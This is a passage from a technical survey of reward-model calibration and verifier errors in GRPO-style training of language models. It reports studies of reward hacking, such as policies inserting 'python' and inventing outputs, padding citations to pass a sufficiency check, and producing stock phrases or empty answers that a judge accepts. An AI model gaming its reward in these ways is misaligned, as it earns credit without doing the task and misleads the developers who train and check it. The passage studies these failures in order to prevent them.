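| GRPO update | same as an answer key | none |

Model E predicts only how hard a prompt is. Its pooled metrics are excellent, but all responses in a group get the same score, so the policy learns nothing. Model D has a very high calibration error, and its AUC is worse than guessing because it scores wrong geometry answers above correct algebra answers. GRPO never compares an algebra answer with a geometry answer, so Model D trains the policy exactly as an answer key would.

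Real scores can have some of Model E's problem. In one comparison in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), with groups of eight responses per prompt, only 15.7% of the variance in rubric scores was between responses to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, and subtracting the group mean removes it. A calibration error or AUC computed on responses pooled across prompts can therefore mostly reflect differences that training discards.

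Recalibration can still change a GRPO update if it changes the relative gaps between scores. Suppose three responses score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and recalibration lowers the middle score to 0.2. The middle response's advantage then falls from 0 to −0.56, so training discourages it. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that GRPO's normalisation cancels shifts and changes of scale but not nonlinear transformations. A Platt fit is nonlinear, so it can change the advantages. But if a group has only two distinct scores, any recalibration that keeps their order leaves the advantages unchanged.

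### Eight wrong answers

Suppose the policy writes eight wrong answers to a hard problem, and a calibrated reward model scores seven of them at 0.02 and one at 0.06. The scores have a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.0132.

| | Advantage at score 0.02 | Advantage at score 0.06 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.005 | +0.035 |

GRPO gives the answer scored 0.06 an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight and the same as if an answer key had accepted only that answer. Its calibrated score means that it is probably wrong, but GRPO loses this information when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO skips that division, so the answer's advantage is 0.035, compared with 0.875 in the answer-key case.

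GRPO may still be updating the model in the right direction. If the scores are calibrated within the prompt, answers that score 0.06 are three times as likely to be correct as answers that score 0.02. But a quirk of wording could also produce that gap of 0.04, and GRPO would respond to it just as strongly. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales their combined variance to 1, so when the responses to a prompt are about equally good, the update is mostly noise. In the paper's experiments with a Bradley–Terry reward model, dropping the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, from 57.0% to 61.2%. Dropping it made little difference on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards.

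Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found a much more damaging case. Wang trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text simulator, with a reward of 10 for success and a small extra reward for predicting what the agent would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the division could turn differences in this small reward into a full-sized training signal. All eleven runs that kept both the prediction reward and the standard division collapsed. On the household tasks, the agents ended up predicting their observations almost perfectly and completing almost no tasks. Cutting the weight of the prediction reward from 0.1 to 0.01 didn't help, because the division cancels the weight. Removing only the division brought success back to the level of runs without the extra reward. A score calibrated to task success wouldn't necessarily fail like this, since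 Wang's extra reward measured something else. But the runs show that a tiny difference in reward can do a lot of damage when little else varies within a group.

Amplification isn't always harmful. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) rewarded a recommender model by the share of people who had named each item it suggested. With this reward, GRPO can give an item named by one person in 40 the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One run with a 3-billion-parameter model diverged. But with a control on response length, a 2-billion-parameter model trained successfully on the same reward, and dividing by each group's standard deviation worked better than using one scale for the whole batch.

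In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) treat the amplification as a reason to use rankings instead of scores. They were training image generators, and their reward models gave similar images nearly identical scores. One reward model's scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. They argue that it is easier to judge which of two similar images is better than to give each a well-calibrated score. Their method compares every pair of images in a group and uses each image's win rate as its reward, which reduced reward hacking.

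Win rates limit the influence of an outlier, but they also hide how uncertain the judge was. If a judge ranked the eight wrong answers consistently, their win rates would run evenly from 0 to 1, and the top answer would get an advantage of 1.53, the same as the best of eight answers that differed widely in quality.

### How low spread slows learning

Without the division, small gaps can cause the opposite problem, where the policy barely learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analysed this using reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's current responses to a prompt. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training. If $V$ is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer.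 The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward used in training, no matter how accurately the reward model ranks responses.

The proof starts from the fact that the gradient is small when likely responses have similar scores. The gradient could still grow quickly once the policy began to move, which would allow fast learning, so Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives are small. The policy therefore can't quickly reach a region where the gradient is large.

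They also proved that, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly can be arbitrarily slow to train against, while one that ranks almost every pair incorrectly can be fast. The fast one gives a single good response a score of 1 and gives all the others low scores in the wrong order. Training is still fast because the policy only has to learn to produce the one high-scoring response. Best-of-$n$ sampling, by contrast, depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfect ranker is always optimal there.

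In their experiments, a strong reward model supplied the true reward, much as in Gao and colleagues' study. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against six other reward models. Five were learned, and the sixth was the true reward multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This last model ranked every pair correctly, but true reward rose more slowly with it than with less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward directly. With longer training on a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

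The table shows how well several properties of the reward models correlated with the rise in true reward after one epoch.

| Property of the reward model | 2.8B policy | 1B policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward variance | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Ranking accuracy on the policy's responses | −0.28 | 0.29 |
| Ranking accuracy on a standard dataset | −0.51 | −0.07 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 | 0.89 |

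Each correlation is computed from only six reward models, and one of them has perfect accuracy but very low variance, which lowers the correlations for accuracy. Variance alone was a fairly weak predictor in three other experiments with 1-billion-parameter policies, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.39. The average of variance and accuracy did better, though its correlation was only 0.29 in one of those experiments.

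Training with the perfectly accurate reward was slow partly because of the algorithm. Razin and colleagues multiplied the scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts and used RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other responses but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Those prompts therefore had almost no influence on training. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which cancels the scaling, so this reward would have given nearly the same updates as the true reward, apart from the effect of the KL penalty.

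They also ran GRPO with four public reward models. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest rise in true reward, 0.131, while the one with the highest variance produced a rise of 0.080. For a Llama policy of similar size, all four produced nearly the same rise. They sampled two responses per prompt, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation turned any gap between the two scores into advantages of +1 and −1. The theorem therefore matters mainly for algorithms without this division, such as the Dr. GRPO form that Agnihotri and Kapoor use.

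### Whether calibration reduces the spread

A calibrated score can't vary more than an answer key. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the answer key's variance is $p(1-p)$. For a score that is calibrated on the responses to that prompt,

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=p(1-p)-\text{Brier score}.$$

If the ten answers that Model A scores in the background table were responses to one prompt, the variance of the answer key's rewards would be 0.24. Model A's Brier score is 0.20, so the variance of its scores would be 0.04, one-sixth as much. Under Razin and colleagues' bound, the minimum training time would be about 1.8 times as long with Model A as with the answer key.

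Calibrating a reward model can increase or decrease the spread of its scores. Calibration pulls overconfident scores towards the average and pushes underconfident scores apart. Model C in the same table scored every correct answer 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.7. Recalibrating these scores to 1 and 0 would raise their variance from 0.0096 to 0.24.

If calibration shrinks all gaps between rewards by the same factor, little is lost, because the ranking and the signal-to-noise ratio stay the same. A developer can compensate for the smaller gaps with a higher learning rate and a lower KL weight. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues did the reverse and multiplied all rewards by a constant to increase their variance, but the trends didn't change. They point out that this also multiplies the noise in the gradient.

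Calibration has a larger effect when it shrinks score differences more on some prompts than on others. Unless scores are divided by their standard deviation within each prompt, the policy learns least from prompts where a calibrated reward model can't distinguish good responses from bad ones. Advocates of calibration consider this a benefit, but those may also be the hard prompts, where the policy has most to learn. Stretching the scores wouldn't help, because the reward model still couldn't separate the responses.

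### Which offline tests predict training results

If the update depends on more than ranking, a benchmark that measures only ranking should predict training results poorly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that more accurate reward models don't necessarily produce better policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick et al., 2024) also compared benchmark results with training results.

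Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark mostly measures how often a reward model scores the one correct response above three incorrect ones. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a 0.87 correlation with performance in best-of-16 sampling. They then used PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, to train policies against 17 reward models. The benchmark identified poor reward models, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies.

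Some of the highest-scoring reward models did little to improve the policy, mainly those built on a language model whose post-training differed from the policy's. Results also dropped when a reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. This fits Razin and colleagues' proof that the best reward model for one policy can be a poor choice for another, because reward variance depends on which responses the policy generates. Both results are reasons to test a reward model on responses from the policy it will train.

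Later work hasn't settled on a replacement for accuracy. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), also concluded that correctness metrics are not enough to predict the results of reinforcement learning. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models capture individual users' preferences, and reports a higher correlation with both best-of-$n$ and PPO results than other benchmarks. The results from Razin and colleagues and from Malik and colleagues show that ranking accuracy is not enough, but neither group tested calibration error as a predictor, so they don't show that calibration is unimportant.

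### Where the scale of the scores still matters

The invariance argument is strongest for GRPO with a single reward, but many training runs use a different setup. In Dr. GRPO, the size of the gaps between rewards determines how much each prompt contributes to the update. *CorrGRPO* (2026) notes that rescaling one prompt's advantages preserves the direction of that prompt's update but can change the direction of the combined update. A reward model that is overconfident only on geometry would therefore give geometry too much influence.

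Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, give a separate reason to drop the division. They trained models to forecast the probability of random events, with a reward based on the log-likelihood of the outcome. On synthetic data, the forecasts had a calibration error of 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. When the forecasts are mostly above 0.5, the rewards in a group are more spread out if the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfident forecasts when they are wrong. This result concerns the policy's calibration, but dropping the division also makes the scale of the reward model's scores matter.

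Scale also matters when developers add rewards. Suppose response X has a correctness score of 0.9 and no style bonus, while response Y has a correctness score of 0.5 and a style bonus of 0.3. X wins by 0.9 to 0.8. If the reward model compresses the correctness scores to 0.6 and 0.4, Y wins by 0.7 to 0.6, although X still has the higher correctness score. GRPO can't undo this, because it normalises only the total. *MO-GRPO* (2025) avoids the problem by normalising each reward before adding them, but this again discards the uncertainty in a calibrated score. With calibrated scores and no normalisation, a developer can decide how much probability of correctness a style bonus is worth.

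Developers also use rewards to decide which prompts to train on. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every response has the same reward, as Gupta and Joshi describe. It would discard the group of eight wrong answers if they were graded with an answer key, but keep the group under the learned scores of 0.02 and 0.06, because those scores differ. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the expected number of correct answers in the group, here 0.2. A developer could then skip groups where this number is below some threshold. Such a threshold wouldn't make sense for scores on an arbitrary scale.

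Learned rewards are attractive partly because they can distinguish between failed attempts, and skipping every such group would give that up. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends graded rewards for this reason, but warns that they give the policy more ways to raise its score without getting more answers right. Using calibrated scores without the division is a compromise, since the policy can still learn from small differences but only makes small updates.

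This protects the policy only when the scores are low. If the reward model gave one of the eight wrong answers 0.95 instead of 0.06, that answer's advantage under Dr. GRPO would be 0.81, almost as large as the 0.875 an answer gets when it is the only one that matches the answer key.

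## The case that exploitable errors decide the outcome

A wrong answer that scores 0.95 does little harm if the policy writes it once by chance, but it can ruin a training run if the policy learns what earned the score and does it again. Some researchers therefore care less about the size or average of a verifier's errors than about whether the policy can find and repeat them. They also argue that a developer who can't remove the errors should prefer scores that are too low to ones that are too high.

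### Random errors mostly slow training

Suppose a checker makes mistakes at random. It accepts an incorrect response with probability $a$ and rejects a correct one with probability $b$, whatever the response looks like. An incorrect response then earns $a$ on average and a correct one earns $1-b$, so

$$E[r \mid c] = a + (1-a-b)\,c.$$

Every response gets the $a$, so subtracting the group mean removes it. What remains is the answer key's signal multiplied by

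$$J = 1-a-b.$$

With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.1$, $J$ is 0.7. If two of eight responses are correct, Dr. GRPO's advantages average +0.525 for the correct responses and −0.175 for the incorrect ones, compared with +0.75 and −0.25 under an answer key. The update points in the right direction on average as long as $J$ is positive, meaning the checker accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones. A developer who knows $a$ and $b$ can restore the full signal on average by rescaling the rewards.

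The policy can learn to answer correctly even if the checker's errors don't average zero. It does so with $a=0.3$ and $b=0$, where the checker overrates incorrect responses by 0.3 on average and never underrates any response.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested the role of $J$ by randomly flipping the verdicts of unit tests on Python problems. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 1,410 updates using GRPO without a KL penalty. The model started at about 12.8% accuracy. The results are averages over five runs.

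| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. Their runs confirm the slowdown, but the noisy policies were still behind when the runs ended, and Rad and colleagues don't claim to know whether those policies would have caught up. Their analysis makes an exception for training with a KL penalty, where the policy settles at the point where the pull of the reward balances the pull back to the starting policy. A smaller $J$ moves that point closer to the start.

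The two runs at $J=0.3$ differ partly because GRPO divides by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. In a large group, the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of an incorrect one by $J/\sigma$. False positives inflate $\sigma$ most on prompts that the policy usually fails, and false negatives inflate it most on prompts that the policy usually solves. At an error rate of 50%, on a prompt with 10% accuracy, false positives alone shrink the gap to 30% of its clean value, and false negatives alone shrink it to 69%. On a prompt with 90% accuracy, the two figures swap. The difference is much smaller in groups of four or eight, but it has the same direction. Whether random false positives are worse than random false negatives therefore depends on how hard the prompts are.

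Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reported the best-known case of noise tolerance. They reversed every reward on a random 40% of questions, so that correct answers got 0 and incorrect ones got 1. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with PPO still climbed from about 5% to a peak of 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with a peak of 75.85% with clean rewards. At 50% flips, where $J$ is zero, training collapsed.

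I think the 72% is a weak test of how well a policy can learn from noisy information, because most of the improvement evidently required no information about correctness. The same model peaked at 70.21% when it was rewarded for phrases such as "we know that" and "first, I need to", regardless of its answer. Llama-3.1-8B, which Lv and colleagues describe as a weaker reasoner, fell to 0% on MATH-500 when they flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, even though $J$ was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

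How noise enters also matters. Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of single responses to do little except slow convergence. But Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies describes an experiment on code in which flipping 10% of individual responses lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by less than 2.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

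A policy can't learn to cause a random flip, because no wording or method makes one more likely. But with the phrase reward, the policy could earn more by writing more of the phrases. Accuracy eventually fell because the policy kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of room for an answer.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built a controlled version of this problem. Their tasks were sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They added one fault at a time to the checker and trained two models against it for up to 500 steps, recording true accuracy separately. Before training, the models' accuracy was 20.6% and 16.2%.

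| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
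| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did limited damage even at a rate of 50%. The last three faults were much worse. When the checker accepted near misses, it was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50. All the responses in a group then got the same reward, and learning stalled.

"Certainly" and "python" are equally irrelevant to arithmetic, but rewarding them had different effects. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then did the sum in the usual way, mostly correctly. The policy rewarded for "python" wrote something resembling Python code and then made up the output. The checker had rewarded it for replacing a working method with one that failed.

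Egashira and colleagues summarise this difference in a number that they call conditional advantage. For a given trigger, it is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from an exact checker. A positive value means that these responses are more often correct than other responses to the same problem. They then used 51 short phrases as triggers, one per training run. Four of the OLMo runs show how the starting frequency and the conditional advantage combine:

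| Trigger | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt over and over instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as bad a sign but half as common. The policy learned to do the arithmetic before that phrase could spread, and using it then brought little benefit. Phrases associated with correct work spread even when they were rare, and training levelled off.

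The overall error rate doesn't predict these outcomes. In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses, so that the checker accepted only those that were slightly too high, or only those that were slightly too low. This checker made strictly fewer mistakes on any given set of responses, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided range taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate on purpose.

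False negatives behave differently because training rewards the policy for avoiding them. Egashira and colleagues made the verifier reject every answer written in English, so at the start it rejected nearly all correct answers and $J$ was close to zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive words. Both then learned arithmetic, after a delay. But if a verifier rejects every answer in some domain, the policy has no way to avoid the false negatives and can't learn anything there.

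### What a trigger has to pay

In a variant of the experiment, the "python" fault worked only some of the time. When it worked 80% of the time, training was slow but didn't fully collapse, and the Qwen run started to collapse and then recovered. When it worked 50% of the time, neither policy exploited it, and training was nearly as good as with an exact checker.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to the trigger's low conditional advantage. That can't be right as it stands, because conditional advantage depends on true correctness, not on how often the faulty rule fires. More likely, solving problems came to earn more reward than using the trigger. A wrong answer containing "python" earned 0.5 on average, and a policy that solves more than half of its problems earns more than that by solving them. The policies started at about 20% accuracy, so the trigger would have earned more at first,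 but presumably their arithmetic improved faster than the use of "python" spread.

If this is correct, a verifier only has to score an exploit below what an honest attempt earns, even if it can't detect the exploit with certainty. A reward model that partly detected the fake Python output and always scored it 0.5 would give the same average reward as the fault that worked half the time. This protection is weaker on hard problems, where an honest attempt that succeeds 5% of the time earns less on average than a trick that scores 0.2.

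A reward model can be calibrated on the starting policy's responses and still give exploits high scores. If the checker accepts 200 correct responses and 5 wrong ones that contain "python", recalibration lowers all 205 scores from 1 to 0.976, so wrong responses containing "python" still earn almost the maximum.

Whether an error is exploitable also depends on the policy. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters, it never wrote "python" during training, so the fault had no effect. But when the checker accepted near misses, the same model did worse than the others, and its accuracy fell during training at every tolerance tested except the smallest, 0.01%.

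Using an exact checker every tenth step largely repaired the runs that had levelled off. The "python" runs still collapsed on that schedule and recovered only when the checker scored every second step. In most of the repaired runs, the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

### Verifiers in ordinary use

Egashira and colleagues inserted faults by hand, but Gupta and Joshi find a similar pattern with natural errors. In one study, a language-model judge tended to approve responses that opened with stock reasoning phrases, and 94.26% of the policy's outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted. False positives don't always lead to collapse, though. In a third study, unit tests that let some wrong programs through inflated the training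 reward by 8.37 points but had almost no effect on held-out accuracy.

Verifiers also differ in which kind of error they tend to make. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer but miss 7% to 14% of correct ones on average. Language-model judges tend to err towards acceptance. On MATH-500, one accepted 33.6% of incorrect responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which gives a $J$ of 0.50. A learned reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, for a $J$ of 0.59. The reward model's figures come from a different test with artificially corrupted answers, so the comparison is rough. Still, the two verifiers have similar values of $J$, while the argument from exploitability suggests that the judge is much more dangerous.

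The evidence is narrow, despite the number of studies. Rad, Lv, Egashira and their colleagues all relied on Qwen models and on tasks from mathematics, arithmetic or code, and Llama's collapse suggests that reward errors may do more damage to other models. Gupta and Joshi also point out that researchers measured almost all published error rates on fixed sets of outputs, and tested most remedies against only one kind of error.

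### Optimistic and pessimistic verifiers

Comparing errors in the two directions requires a task where the true reward is known exactly and the verifier can be wrong in realistic ways. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses an access-control task. A small program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, and the language model has to explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can work out exactly which features mattered. The true score combines precision, the share of cited features that mattered, with recall, which measures how fully the explanation covers a minimal set of features that settles the decision. It also deducts points for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

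Arunkumar and colleagues then degraded this exact verifier in seven ways. Before training, they measured each version's selection error, which is how often it scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half an error. They also recorded whether its scores were too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). Finally, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps and scored the results with the exact verifier. The model scored 0.731 before training.

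| Verifier used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Confuses some related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads 5% of citations at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of citations at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of citations at random | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
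| Checks only that the cited features suffice | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

Where the table gives two scores, they come from two random seeds. The sufficiency check is the clearest case of hacking. It tests whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, and adding irrelevant features never makes them insufficient, so the policy learned to pad its citations. In one late example, it cited eight features when three were enough to settle the decision. On held-out requests, the trained policy scored 0.940 on the sufficiency check, while its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The recall check also fails to penalise irrelevant features, and it led to the same behaviour.

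The verifier that checked only the decision failed for another reason. Nearly every response already stated the right decision, so all the rewards in a group were usually 1, and 137 of the 150 steps gave the policy no training signal.

One of the harmless verifiers was badly miscalibrated. It worked from an outdated copy of the program with one rule missing, and by the end of training its scores were more than 0.3 too low. The policies trained on it still reached 0.875 and 0.840, about as good as with the exact verifier, because it mostly ranked explanations correctly. A language-model judge was also harmless in the one run that used it, and the policy reached 0.865. The audit had found this judge slightly pessimistic, with a selection error of 0.090, though Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected it to be hacked because its scores looked too high early in training.

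Across 13 runs, they fitted the loss in true score, relative to training on the exact verifier, as

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u,$$

where $s$ is the selection error, measured again on the training tasks, and $u$ is the share of steps on which the rewards in a group differed. The slope $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so an optimistic verifier did 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking. Their explanation is that an optimistic verifier rewards some bad behaviour that the policy can reach, while a pessimistic one withholds reward from good behaviour and wastes part of the signal.

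The asymmetry holds per unit of misranking that reaches the policy, and it is easy to overstate. In the table, misreading 15% of citations did about as much damage as the sufficiency check, despite a lower selection error. Misreading 30% led to a final score as low as those of the hacked runs. A pessimistic verifier that makes enough mistakes leaves the policy no better off than an exploitable one does.

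Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, a second model and several other changes. The sufficiency check did damage in all 10 replication runs, by more than two standard errors in 7 of them. But the damage was smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. Optimistic verifiers were again worse, by a factor of 3.2 (interval 1.0 to 10.5). They therefore claim only the direction of the effect, not its size. One result suggests the problem could grow with capability. The damage was close to zero (0.017) with a weakly trained starting model and rose to 0.087 after more initial training of the same model.

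The hacked model also kept padding its citations on real access rules that it had never seen. It had the highest overall score of the models tested, because citing nearly everything happened to raise the score on those rules, but its precision was tied for the lowest.

They advise leaning towards pessimism if one has to choose. The case for this is weak when errors are purely random. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, OLMo lost more from random false negatives than from random false positives, and Arunkumar and colleagues mention a GSM8K study by Mitsuhashi and colleagues with the same result. The argument for pessimism depends on the policy being able to learn to cause the errors.

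### Cautious scoring

Lowering every score by the same amount leaves the advantages unchanged, so a cautious method has to lower some scores more than others, ideally those of responses that the reward model scores less reliably. A common approach is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. The final score can be the average of their scores minus a multiple of the standard deviation, or the lowest of their scores. Here is an invented example with five responses to one prompt.

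| Response | Three reward models | Average | Average minus one standard deviation | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, usual method | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Correct, unusual method | 0.90, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Wrong, fools one model | 0.95, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Wrong, fools all three | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Wrong, fools none | 0.15, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

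With the first reward model alone, the response that exploits the model's error would tie for the highest score. Both cautious rules score that response far below the usual correct answer, so training gives the policy no incentive to repeat it.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer version of the lowest score. The paper identifies two sources of error in a process reward model's estimates of the chance of success. Too little training data can make the estimates too high or too low. The training labels also often come from a stronger policy than the one the reward model will later judge, which makes its scores too high. For example, a strong policy might correctly finish a half-written solution 80% of the time, while a weaker one does so 50% of the time.

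Their reward model has 20 output heads on one shared network. Each head is a small network that produces its own score, and a fixed random function added to each one keeps them from becoming identical. A further small network weights the heads by how reliable it expects each to be for the solution at hand, having learned this from held-out data. Then comes the cautious step, which multiplies the weight of head $m$, with score $r_m$, by

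$$e^{-r_m/0.05}.$$

A head that scores 0.1 lower than another gets about 7.4 times as much extra weight. If two equally reliable heads score 0.9 and 0.7, the final score is 0.70, almost exactly the lower score. A constant larger than 0.05 would bring the result closer to the ordinary weighted average.

The average calibration error on four benchmarks of problems with images fell from 0.257 with a standard process reward model to 0.186 with a method that includes a cautious step, which deliberately shifts scores downward. Removing that step made calibration worse. Caution can therefore improve calibration when a reward model starts out too optimistic, though the same shift would make an already calibrated model's scores too low.

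Qiao and colleagues also used the scores to pick the best of 16 answers. Average accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 55.0% for the standard process reward model. They didn't train a policy on the scores, so the policy had no chance to learn from what the reward model accepted, and the results don't show whether caution prevents hacking. They cite earlier work in which groups of reward models reduced over-optimisation, including *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023), which concluded that such groups "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

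### Underpaid answers and shared mistakes

Using the lowest scores as a precaution can penalize correct answers that look unfamiliar. In the invented example, the unusual correct answer has a Dr. GRPO advantage of +0.07 with average scores but −0.09 with the lowest scores, so training on the lowest scores makes it less likely. Scores vary between reward models for both new methods and tricks because neither looks much like the models' training data. A policy trained this way may stick to standard solutions.

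Rejecting correct responses probably does the most harm on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. They also report a study in which fixing a rule-based checker's false negatives raised final accuracy from 51.82% to 54.46%. That loss of accuracy is small compared with the collapse in the "python" runs, but it occurs in every run, including those where the policy would never have found an exploit.

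Cautious scoring also fails when the reward models share an error. In the example, the wrong answer that all three models overrate gets the highest score under every rule, because there is no disagreement to penalise. Reward models often have the same base model or similar training data, and in Qiao and colleagues' design all 20 heads use the same internal representation of the solution. If that representation does not encode a flaw, none of the heads can detect it.

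Judges from different developers also provide overlapping information. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language-model judges carry about as much information as two independent votes. If every pair of judges were equally correlated, the correlation would be about 0.44, and adding more judges of the same kind would never raise the total above 2.3 independent votes.

Training against the lowest score from several reward models makes their shared errors more important. Tricks that fool only one model earn little reward, so the policy drops them, but it will keep any trick it finds that fools every model, because that still earns the full reward.

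## Does calibration make the training signal unbiased?

A reward model can be perfectly calibrated on the policy's current responses and still push the policy towards wrong answers. Shum and colleagues offer a proof in an appendix that a calibrated reward gives the same expected policy update as an answer key, but the proof skips a step. If their conclusion were right, a policy couldn't learn to trigger a reward model's errors while the scores stayed calibrated.

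### The missing step

Training moves the policy's parameters along the gradient of the expected reward. For a single prompt, a standard identity gives this gradient as

$$\nabla E_\pi[r]=E_\pi\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\,\big].$$

The vector $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is the direction in which the parameters must move to make response $y$ more probable, and the reward sets how strongly $y$ pulls them that way. The gradient for an answer key has the correctness $c(y)$ in place of $r(y)$. Shum and colleagues claim that if $E[c\mid r]=r$, then

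$$E_\pi[\,r\,\nabla\log\pi\,]=E_\pi[\,c\,\nabla\log\pi\,].$$

Calibration lets us replace $r$ on the left with $E[c\mid r]$, the average correctness of all responses with that score. Getting to the right side also requires replacing this average with $c(y)$, the correctness of one particular response. That step would be valid if $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ depended only on the score, but it depends on the whole response. The paper's formula for the bias of a miscalibrated reward model relies on the same substitution. It measures the gap between $r$ and $E[c\mid r]$, so it gives zero for every calibrated model, whatever that model's errors on individual responses.

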